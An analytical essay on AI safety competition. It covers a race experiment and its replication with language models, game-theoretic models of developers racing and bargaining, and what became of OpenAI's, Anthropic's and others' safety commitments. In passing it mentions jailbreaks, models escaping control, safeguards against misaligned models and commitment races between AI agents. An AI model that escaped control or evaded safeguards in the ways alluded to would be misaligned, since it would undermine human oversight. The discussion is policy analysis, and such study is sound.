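A game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners, but not losers, risked losing everything they had earned in the game if they had chosen the unsafe option. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

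The prize is much larger than the other payoffs. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the game lasts nine rounds, and the opponent always chooses safe. A participant who also always chooses safe gets 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A participant who chooses unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4, but with a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected value is about 99. Choosing unsafe in every round has an expected value of only about 12. Participants therefore have an incentive to take just enough risk to finish ahead, rather than to abandon safety completely.

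Participants chose the unsafe option in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in about 56% when it was 60% or 90% (from the second round on). The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found essentially no difference (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread between people, was −0.03). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount (d was about 0.34 and 0.32). Participants' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

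After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their opponents. A participant's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe, in a regression that controlled for the participant's own last choice and position in the race.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when participants' first-round choices were left out of the regression. In a simpler regression, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. In a different analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the effects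 of the opponent's last move and race position both fell just short of significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

The participants were also risking a couple of pounds of their own, whereas a developer's accident could harm people outside the race. The experiment does suggest that unsafe choices can spread from one competitor to the other even when the personal risk is high. A rule that prevents the first cut in safety might then prevent later ones, but the experiment didn't test this because participants couldn't make binding commitments.

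Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models in August. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had chosen the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. Each model mostly repeated a few patterns of play. An algorithm that sorted games by their sequence of moves found eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

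The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 20% of decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option in 63% of decisions when leading and 50% when last.

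A language model can give a valid answer without following the game, so these rates may not measure how cautious each model is. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't run this full test on the seven models they compared with humans. Still, the replication shows that identical payoffs can produce very different amounts of unsafe play, depending on who or what is choosing.

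### Does the race model fit AI development?

Some critics accept that competition is dangerous but deny that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoff matrix that supporters of racing have in mind, then argues that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks of moving fast. Racing also makes opponents more likely to race. Given these drawbacks, racing may not be in a country's own interest, even ignoring its effects on the rest of the world.

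The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works this out with numbers. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and losing control of the AI costs both sides D. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing changes. Suppose that W is 1 and D is 9. One side's expected payoffs are then:

| | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
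|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0 | 0 |
| **It builds, the other pauses** | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Both build** | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **It pauses, the other builds** | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the chance of losing control is 5%, each side does better by building whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side that expects the other to pause does better by pausing too. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but could each catch a rabbit alone. Both sides pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both building. The game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad losing control is. That threshold is 10% here. It would be 50% if W and D were equal, and 1% if D were 99 times W.

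A rule for a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties, but in a stag hunt each side mainly needs assurance that the other is complying, which monitoring could largely provide. Gan reports a related result from Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, in which two firms keep racing forever if risk is low but not if it is high.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, players decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe harms them all equally, whoever causes it. Because the harm is the same whether a player goes first or second, it cancels out when the player compares the two options, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing.

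The disagreement is over whether restraint prevents the catastrophe or only changes who causes it. In the essay, two sides that both pause avoid the risk altogether, whereas in Tan's comparison a player that waits still faces the risk from its rival. A developer that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless is in Tan's situation, while one that expects them to match its restraint is in a stag hunt. A credible common rule could therefore change the payoffs and also lead developers to expect restraint from their rivals.

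The essay treats building as all or nothing, but developers choose how much to invest in safety, and a small cut may look harmless when a full breach would not. A reader's comment also points out that building superintelligence soon could let the people deciding avoid aging and live vastly longer. If they value that highly, W rises relative to D and the prisoner's dilemma returns at higher levels of risk.

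The essay also assumes that the winner takes everything. So far, though, leads have been temporary, and companies that lose the top ECI score keep their customers and keep developing. Supporters of the race model can answer that earlier leads don't predict the last one, since a company whose AI begins to improve itself rapidly might never be caught. Nobody can test that in advance, but developers will race if they believe it.

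Several of the results depend heavily on a large prize for coming first. In Armstrong's model, two teams with μ = 1 that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety once enmity falls to 0.5. In *The Suicide Region*, an earlier version of Tan's paper, racing at a negative value also depends on a winner-takes-all prize. The experiment gave almost everything to whoever finished half a step ahead, so its rates of unsafe play are probably a poor guide to markets where second place is profitable.

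Developers have reason to ignore harm to others whether or not there is a prize for finishing first. Gan calculates that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of a common rule, because each company's research would advance every company's models and the company would bear all the danger that this added to its own stake. Ordinary competition doesn't have this effect, so even if second place were just as profitable as first, each developer would save the whole cost of any safety work it cut and bear only part of any resulting disaster.

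## Which bargaining failures can a prior commitment prevent?

The race models mostly leave out negotiation. Developers who would all gain from more safety investment could agree on it among themselves or with a government, and departments inside one company already bargain over it at every budget meeting. These talks can fail even when every party would prefer a deal to no deal. A prior rule can prevent failures caused by time inconsistency and hold-up. It can also prevent those caused by shifts in bargaining power, if a party would lose enough by leaving the deal. It helps little when one side has information the other lacks.

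### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a competent, well-meaning person who picks the best option each time often does worse than one who follows a rule. This argument helped win the two economists the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. Milton Friedman had already favored rules because policymakers don't know when or how strongly their measures will work. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if policymakers know both.

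Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the government's best option is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays. A law against building on the plain avoids the expense.

The general problem arises over two periods. In the first, people act partly on what they expect the policymaker to do in the second. By the second period, those actions are already taken, and a policymaker who picks the best remaining option ignores how the expectation of that choice influenced those actions. Kydland and Prescott call a plan consistent if each step is the best one given what has already happened and that the policymaker will choose later steps the same way. A consistent plan is also the best plan only if later policy has no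 effect on earlier actions, or if those actions don't matter to the policymaker's goal.

The same thing can happen inside an AI company (the numbers are invented). The board values the release of a new model at 10 and puts the expected harm from releasing it without safeguards at 6. The research division can remove this harm by spending 3 on safeguards, but it has to start a year before the release. If the model is ready and the safeguards aren't, releasing it is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and shelving it is worth nothing, so the board releases it. The research division expects this and doesn't prepare the safeguards. If a rule that the board can't waive forbids releasing models without safeguards, the division prepares them because it wants its model released, and the company ends up with 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 4.

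The rule can backfire if the safeguards fail, because the company then has to shelve a model it would have valued at 4. With a 20% chance of failure, the rule is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, which is still more than 4. If the chance of failure is above 30%, discretion is better. An if-then commitment is therefore safer for safeguards that engineers roughly know how to build than for ones that need a scientific breakthrough.

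Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the argument into short algebra. People first form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and a central bank then chooses actual inflation, π. The bank tries to minimize

cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the benefit of more inflation than people expected, which can reduce unemployment or the real value of government debt. Taking expectations as given, the bank does best with π = b/a. But people can work this out too. They expect b/a, the surprise vanishes, and the bank bears a cost of b²/2a. With a = 1 and b = 2, the outcomes are:

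| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank follows a zero-inflation rule** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bank has discretion** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Bank breaks a rule that people trusted** | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Under discretion, the bank causes inflation without getting the benefit. For a developer, π could stand for how far its safety investment falls below the level it would like to promise, and the surprise could stand for the advantage it gains over rivals, customers or regulators who relax because they believe the promise. If they expect the shortfall, they don't relax, and the developer takes on the danger without gaining that advantage. The comparison is loose, since a cut in safety can speed a developer up even if everyone foresees it. But it shows how a developer could benefit from binding itself even if no rival does the same.

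Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's example, people respond to a broken promise by expecting the discretionary rate for one period, after which they trust the bank again. Breaking the zero-inflation rule gains the bank b²/2a now and costs it the same amount one period later. A later loss counts for only a fraction, q, of an immediate one, so the bank breaks the rule. It can keep a laxer promise, though. The lowest inflation rate at which cheating doesn't pay is

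π = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

This is about 5% of the discretionary rate if q is 0.9, and a third of it if q is 0.5. Longer punishments would support stricter promises. A company that expects the decisive stage of the race within a year has a low q, so concern for its reputation protects safety least when its models are likely to be most dangerous. Barro and Gordon (1981) define discretion in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* as the subset of rules that guarantee nothing about future behavior. A safety policy that only reputation protects gets closer to that description as q falls.

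### Hold-up

Some promises matter because another party has to invest before the promise is kept. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expect the government to do that have much less reason to invest. Economists call the problem hold-up when the investor loses the returns in a negotiation.

Suppose safety training costs an AI company 6 and makes its model worth 10 more to a customer. If the two negotiate the price after the training, the company can't recover the 6 by walking away, and an equal split of the 10 gives it 5. It would lose 1, so it skips the training, even though training would create a net gain of 4. A contract signed before the training, at any price between 6 and 10, solves the problem.

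Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business can add its own safety training before it starts selling. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, for example when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking. A safer model is therefore worth more to them, but the provider's fee rises by only part of that extra value.

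In one case, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. This case assumes subscription fees, equal bargaining power, businesses that also do some training, and a provider whose safety data carries over moderately well to the businesses' own tasks (a value of 0.5 for Tsoy's transfer parameter).

In this case, each business makes up the difference itself, so the chatbots don't necessarily become less safe. The main loss is that the businesses all repeat work the provider could have done once. But if the best amount of provider training would leave the businesses nothing useful to add, underinvestment can lower the safety of the final product.

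In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for the provider's safety level raises the provider's investment, but a strict minimum may drive it out of the market, because it still has to pay for training that largely benefits others. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy, partly financed by taxes on the companies involved, could help. A rule that fixes only how much to invest, as most of the proposed formulas for AI safety do, therefore leaves part of the hold-up problem unsolved, because it doesn't specify who compensates the developer.

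Tsoy's model has one provider, assumes perfect enforcement of regulations, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The last omission matters most here because most people who would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe never negotiate a fee with the developer. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass them, but even a perfect contract with them would give the developer little reward for protecting everyone else.

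### Shifting power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when fighting wastes resources they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon gives two main explanations for why they may still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which can happen when one side is about to grow stronger.

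In a hypothetical example, two states share something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. State B has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on. War costs it 2, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to B. If B waits, State A will be stronger and can demand 0.9 a year from next year on, the most B would concede without fighting. Even if A lets B have everything this year, waiting is worth only 1.9 to B. B therefore attacks, although a permanent equal split would have been worth 5 to each side.

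In Fearon's general formula, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's share relative to this year's. The declining state may be certain that its rival will never attack. What it fears is the peace that it will have to accept later.

Territory can create the same problem when it is a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in such disputes, in wars against rising powers, and in attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first. Computing power resembles those islands because a developer that gives some up weakens its position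 in the next negotiation.

The problem can arise between developers without any threat of war. Suppose two developers, A and B, can share 20 if both show restraint. If talks fail, each gets 6. The deal creates a gain of 20 − 12 = 8, and splitting it equally gives each developer 6 + 4 = 10.

Before the talks, A can spend 2 on racing ahead. This changes the breakdown payoffs to 11 for A and 3 for B. The deal now creates a gain of only 6, and an equal split of it gives A 14 and B 6. After paying for the race, A nets 12. If both race, neither gains an advantage, so each gets 10 and nets 8:

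| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 each | 6 for A, 12 for B |
| **A races** | 12 for A, 6 for B | 8 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a better position in the next negotiation is enough incentive for each developer, even if it wins nothing outright. By the same arithmetic, a developer that invests in safety gets a worse bargain. If B moves staff from capability to safety and its breakdown payoff falls from 6 to 4 while A's stays at 6, A gets 11 and B gets 9 in the next bargain. B loses 1 in addition to whatever it spent on the safety work.

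Now suppose they fix the split at 10 each in advance and rule out renegotiation. A developer that races and stays in the deal nets 10 − 2 = 8. One that races and leaves nets 11 − 2 = 9. Both are less than the 10 it would get by not racing, so it no longer has a motive to race.

The fixed split is less reliable if A gets ahead by luck, at no cost. A then gets 11 by leaving and only 10 by staying, so it leaves unless leaving costs more than 1. If A leaves, the two developers get a total of 14 instead of 20. An exit cost is also necessary if racing costs only 0.5 instead of 2, because A could then race, leave and net 10.5, which is more than the 10 it gets by staying.

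Renegotiation is hard to rule out because both developers want to reopen the deal after A's lucky breakthrough. B would rather accept 6 in a new bargain than get 3 from a breakdown. But if A expects B to give in, racing ahead is again worth 12 to A. The promise never to renegotiate is itself time-inconsistent, so the developers need an arrangement that holds them to the original split even when both want to change it.

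They could instead agree to raise A's share to 11, just enough to keep it from leaving, and give B 9. A lucky developer would then stay, while one that spent 2 on racing would still net only 9. This works only if the developers can stop the adjustment from becoming a full renegotiation, and if B knows what A would actually get by leaving.

As another remedy, Fearon suggests that a rising state may benefit from giving away or limiting some of its new strength, since that can save it from being attacked. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A leading developer could similarly license a breakthrough to its rivals, but it would have to value the deal more than its lead. The license might also speed up dangerous research elsewhere.

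### Private information

Now suppose that A has an unreleased model, and B doesn't know whether it is ordinary or a breakthrough. If bargaining breaks down, an ordinary model leaves each with 6, and a breakthrough leaves A with 11 and B with 3. B can make one offer, and we assume A accepts when indifferent. If B offers 11, A accepts either way and B keeps 9. If B offers 6, A accepts only if the model is ordinary, in which case B keeps 14.

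With a 30% chance of a breakthrough, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 3 = 10.7 to B, more than the 9 it would get from the high offer. B therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk that the talks fail. It would make the high offer only if the chance of a breakthrough exceeded about 45%. The talks can thus fail without either developer making a mistake, and when they do, the developers together lose 6.

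A can't solve the problem by announcing a breakthrough, because it would also announce one if it had only an ordinary model, to get the better offer. Fearon proves a similar result for a game in which one state makes a single demand without knowing what war would cost the other. If the state making the demand doesn't randomize its choice, letting the other state make announcements first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

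One side may be unable to prove its strength without reducing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave an immediate attack even odds of success. Fearon argues that Russia would have dismissed Japanese claims of strength, and that revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed. An AI developer faces a similar choice if explaining why its secret model is so capable would show its rivals how to build one.

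A prior rule doesn't remove this risk. If B proposes a fixed split of 10 each, A signs if its model is ordinary and refuses if it already has a breakthrough, so the chance of failure is still 30%. A high exit cost makes A with a breakthrough even less willing to sign. If the developers sign before either knows who will get ahead, neither has a secret yet and the rule can hold them to the deal, but it doesn't make them reveal what they learn later. A formula that depends on capability also gives developers a new reason to hide it. Under the invented ECI formula, a developer could nearly halve its required safety share by making a 174-point model look like a 165-point one.

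Inspections could reduce the secrecy, but they wouldn't settle every disagreement. Fearon distinguishes private information from cases in which people with the same facts reach different conclusions because the subject is too complicated. He suspects this complexity may be a more important source of disagreement about military strength, since he knows of no clear example of leaders lowering their estimate of their own chances because an opponent stood firm in a crisis. Developers, too, can read the same test results and disagree about how likely their systems are to escape control.

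### The fight over the formula

The parties also have to agree on a rule, and they may fight over its terms as hard as they would have fought over each year's spending. Suppose two developers' best models score 174 and 165 on the ECI. The invented formula requires 9.5% from the leader and 5% from the follower if it uses each developer's own score, but 9.5% from both if it uses the frontier score. The leader prefers the frontier version, and the follower prefers the own-score version. Even if both would prefer either version to no rule, they might go a long time without agreeing on one.

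Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows why a lasting rule can make this worse. In his model, two states have to choose one of two deals before they can start cooperating. The first state gets a share x under the deal it prefers and a smaller share y under the other, and the second state gets the rest. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede. If neither concedes at once, the expected delay is

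(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs of not cooperating. If the choice is between a 60–40 and a 40–60 split, and each cost is 0.2, the expected delay is 20 months at a discount rate of 10% a year. At 5%, it is 40 months. The frontier would rise about 23 ECI points in 20 months if it kept gaining 14 a year.

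Patient states hold out longer because a better deal benefits them for years to come. Patience also helps them keep a deal, since a state that cares little about the future has more to gain from cheating. Better monitoring likewise makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach, because states have more reason to hold out for good terms if the deal will last. If they expect any deal to collapse, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and one of them may concede immediately without intending to comply. The fact that companies readily sign vague safety pledges is therefore poor evidence that they would quickly agree on a strict formula.

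Negotiators can shorten the delay. At a discount rate of 10%, narrowing the choice to 55–45 or 45–55 cuts it from 20 months to about nine. A rule that expires after a few years also leaves less to fight over, though it gives developers less reason to comply as the end approaches. Fear of catastrophe also shortens the delay. If each side's loss from not cooperating is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the delay for the original choice falls to about 13 months. Fearon's model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually find a compromise between them.

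Case-by-case bargaining lowers the stakes of each negotiation, but it gives both sides a reason to race for a better position before each one. In the worked example, this racing wastes 4 out of 20 each time. A slow negotiation over a lasting rule can be worthwhile if it replaces many such rounds, provided that dangerous systems don't arrive before it ends.

### Committing too soon

A bargainer can also try to win by committing first. Suppose that A irrevocably demands 13 of the 20. B gets 7 by accepting and 6 by refusing, so it accepts, and A gets 3 more than an even split. But if B irrevocably demands 12 at the same time, the demands add up to 25, the talks fail, and each gets 6.

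In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too early can end in disaster. Such an agent doesn't care whether its poor options result from another agent's malicious behavior, so others can profit by restricting its options first. Kokotajlo held these claims only weakly at first, but by September 2020 considered the problem among the most important to think about.

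An AI that can make binding commitments may also be able to see the trap, but skill at other kinds of problems doesn't guarantee this. People might also build a bad bargaining policy into an early system before it could recognize the mistake.

Another reply is to make excessive demands unprofitable. A could decide in advance to always accept an equal split, but to accept a demand for 12 only 60% of the time. B would then expect 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6 from demanding 12, less than the 10 it would get from an equal split. This requires A and B to have similar ideas of fairness. If B sincerely believes that it deserves 11, and A accepts that demand 75% of the time, a quarter of their negotiations fail even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

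*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is more optimistic, at least in its title. The post originally argued that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The post now claims only that its solution might keep a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

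For companies, the danger is limited so far because they can take back most of their promises. Stronger commitment devices would make safety rules more reliable but also make a rash demand harder to withdraw. The danger also depends on what companies promise. Two developers can both keep a promise to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, but they can end up in a commitment race if each vows to show restraint only under the formula that suits it.

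### Rivals, governments and departments

Between developers, shifting power is probably the hardest of these problems for a rule to overcome. The top ECI score has changed hands about once every four months, so developers would have to keep to a fixed split through many lucky breakthroughs. A developer that expects to be overtaken soon gains less by abandoning the split, so short leads threaten the rule less than long ones, and a lead that looks permanent threatens it most.

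If hospitals, banks and the armed forces come to depend on a model before it has adequate safeguards, shutting it down may do more harm than leaving it running. A developer that expects this has less reason to prepare the safeguards. Setting the requirement in law before customers depend on the model keeps the government from having to choose between shutting it down and leaving it running without adequate safeguards. A government that expects its influence over developers to shrink also has a reason to impose harsh restrictions early, even if both it and the developers would prefer a moderate rule that lasted.

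The stakes are higher between governments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds, chiefly because the leading state can't credibly promise restraint afterwards. The theory fits well because few technologies could shift power so much. But Fearon is cautious about how much the fear of a rival's growing power explains. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing strength, but he doubts that this alone caused the First World War and thinks it more likely made them willing to take greater risks.

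A fixed share is more likely to work inside one company. A research division that gets more chips this year can build the model that earns next year's revenue, then use that success to ask for still more. A minimum share for safety stops this cycle, and the division can't respond by leaving with its chips. Departments still know things the board doesn't, so the safety team may exaggerate how many chips it can use, and the research division may exaggerate what it would lose. A fixed share removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also gives the board less reason to listen when the safety team truthfully reports that it has more chips than its staff can use.

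## What became of company commitments and of ad hoc restraint?

Few of the rules that AI developers have adopted carry much of a penalty for abandoning them. The companies wrote the rules, judged their own compliance and kept the right to change the text, and they often weakened or dropped their promises when keeping them required a large sacrifice. Developers have also held back without any rule, most of all in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed work on their strongest models. Most of this restraint was brief, and much of it came after something had gone wrong.

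### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised that over the next four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. This is probably the closest a frontier developer has come to adopting a minimum share of computing power for safety.

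The promise was vaguer than it looked. It covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so the amount stayed fixed while the company kept buying chips. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of its 2023 stock is 2.5% of its 2026 stock. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get equal amounts each year or most of its allotment towards the end, so giving it little in the first year didn't clearly break the promise.

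In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned the week before, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike had said under his own name that the team was sometimes struggling for computing power. OpenAI had published no figures that could confirm or refute the report.

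According to Fortune, managers gave other uses of the chips priority each time the team asked, so the pledge failed without any dramatic change in the race. The invented budget meeting settles on 6% every January in much the same way. Nobody outside the company could see the allocation, and the team couldn't enforce the pledge. Leike resigned and complained in public, which embarrassed OpenAI but didn't get the team its chips.

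### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a much more detailed if-then promise. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, explains the two levels that mattered most. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon.

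Each level required its own safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic promised that if it could not provide the safeguards a model's level required, it would pause training or delay release until it could. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, and did not need the agreement of any rival, customer or regulator.

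The policy briefly delayed an Anthropic release in February 2025. Members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was nearly ready, rivals were rushing out their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the model back for almost a week of further tests, which showed it was less capable than the team had feared. Amodei called the decision painful, according to Infobae. The company was evidently willing to delay a release by a few days for testing, even under pressure. It is unclear whether it would have accepted a delay of months, because the test results allowed the release.

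A harder test came that May, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached ASL-3. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and released the model, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the model's weights. The old standard may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic still made the requirement easier shortly before meeting it.

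Such a policy also puts pressure on the people who evaluate the models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer, as saying that Anthropic's earlier policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models weren't capable enough to trigger the safeguards. Wrongly reporting a dangerous capability may hold up the company for months, while missing one causes no immediate delay and may never be noticed. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He isn't a neutral witness, but he was describing a flaw in a policy he had helped design, so his account of the pressure is fairly credible.

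In bargaining theory, a developer has a reason to hide its capability from rivals. Karnofsky's account suggests that people inside a company face a similar incentive, even though they may be trying to be honest.

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fall short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His reasoning is the same as in the earlier payoff table. The new condition greatly weakens the original promise, because the company with the top ECI score changes so often that Anthropic will rarely have a lead it can count on keeping through a long pause.

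Version 3.0 relies on published risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic sets for itself. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and the new method was meant to find at least as much as all the bounty's participants combined, for safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The company had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records it as completed on October 6, almost three months early.

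That goal was specific and Anthropic did the work, so the new policy has some substance. But a goal like this only commits the company to a task, while the pause clause required it to stop if its safeguards weren't good enough. Anthropic also wrote the report used to judge whether it had succeeded. The company archives goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified", and the archive at least keeps their old wording public.

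Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in July 2024 that AI companies would easily discard safety policies that became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher, whose organization, the Midas Project, tracks changes to these policies, thinks the stricter requirements were sound and that the policy failed because they applied to Anthropic alone.

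Defenders of the approach say they had hoped for much more political support for slowing AI when safety required it. They add that campaigns for an immediate pause were no more successful, while testing for dangerous capabilities and preparing matching safeguards became normal practice at the large developers. Other critics reply that safety advocates spent years on company policies when they could have been persuading legislators to slow development directly. There is no way to find out which would have achieved more.

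### Other companies' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which plays the same role as Anthropic's policy, includes an exception written in advance. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, treats this as competitive pressure written into a safety rule.

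The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition prevents a full race to the bottom, but "more protective" could mean only slightly more, so a rival's careless release could lead OpenAI to lower its requirements to just above that rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

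Still, a clause like this could discourage rivals from cutting safety. In the payoff table, each developer gets 3 if both stay at 25%. A rival that drops to 5% gets 4 if the other developer stays at 25%, but only 2 if the other follows. A rival that expects OpenAI to follow therefore has less reason to drop first, provided that it was already willing to give 25% to safety and that OpenAI responds quickly.

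Disputes over wording can weaken a rule as much as an escape clause does. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. It also says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

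Google's dispute was about what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. In the same month, an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model.

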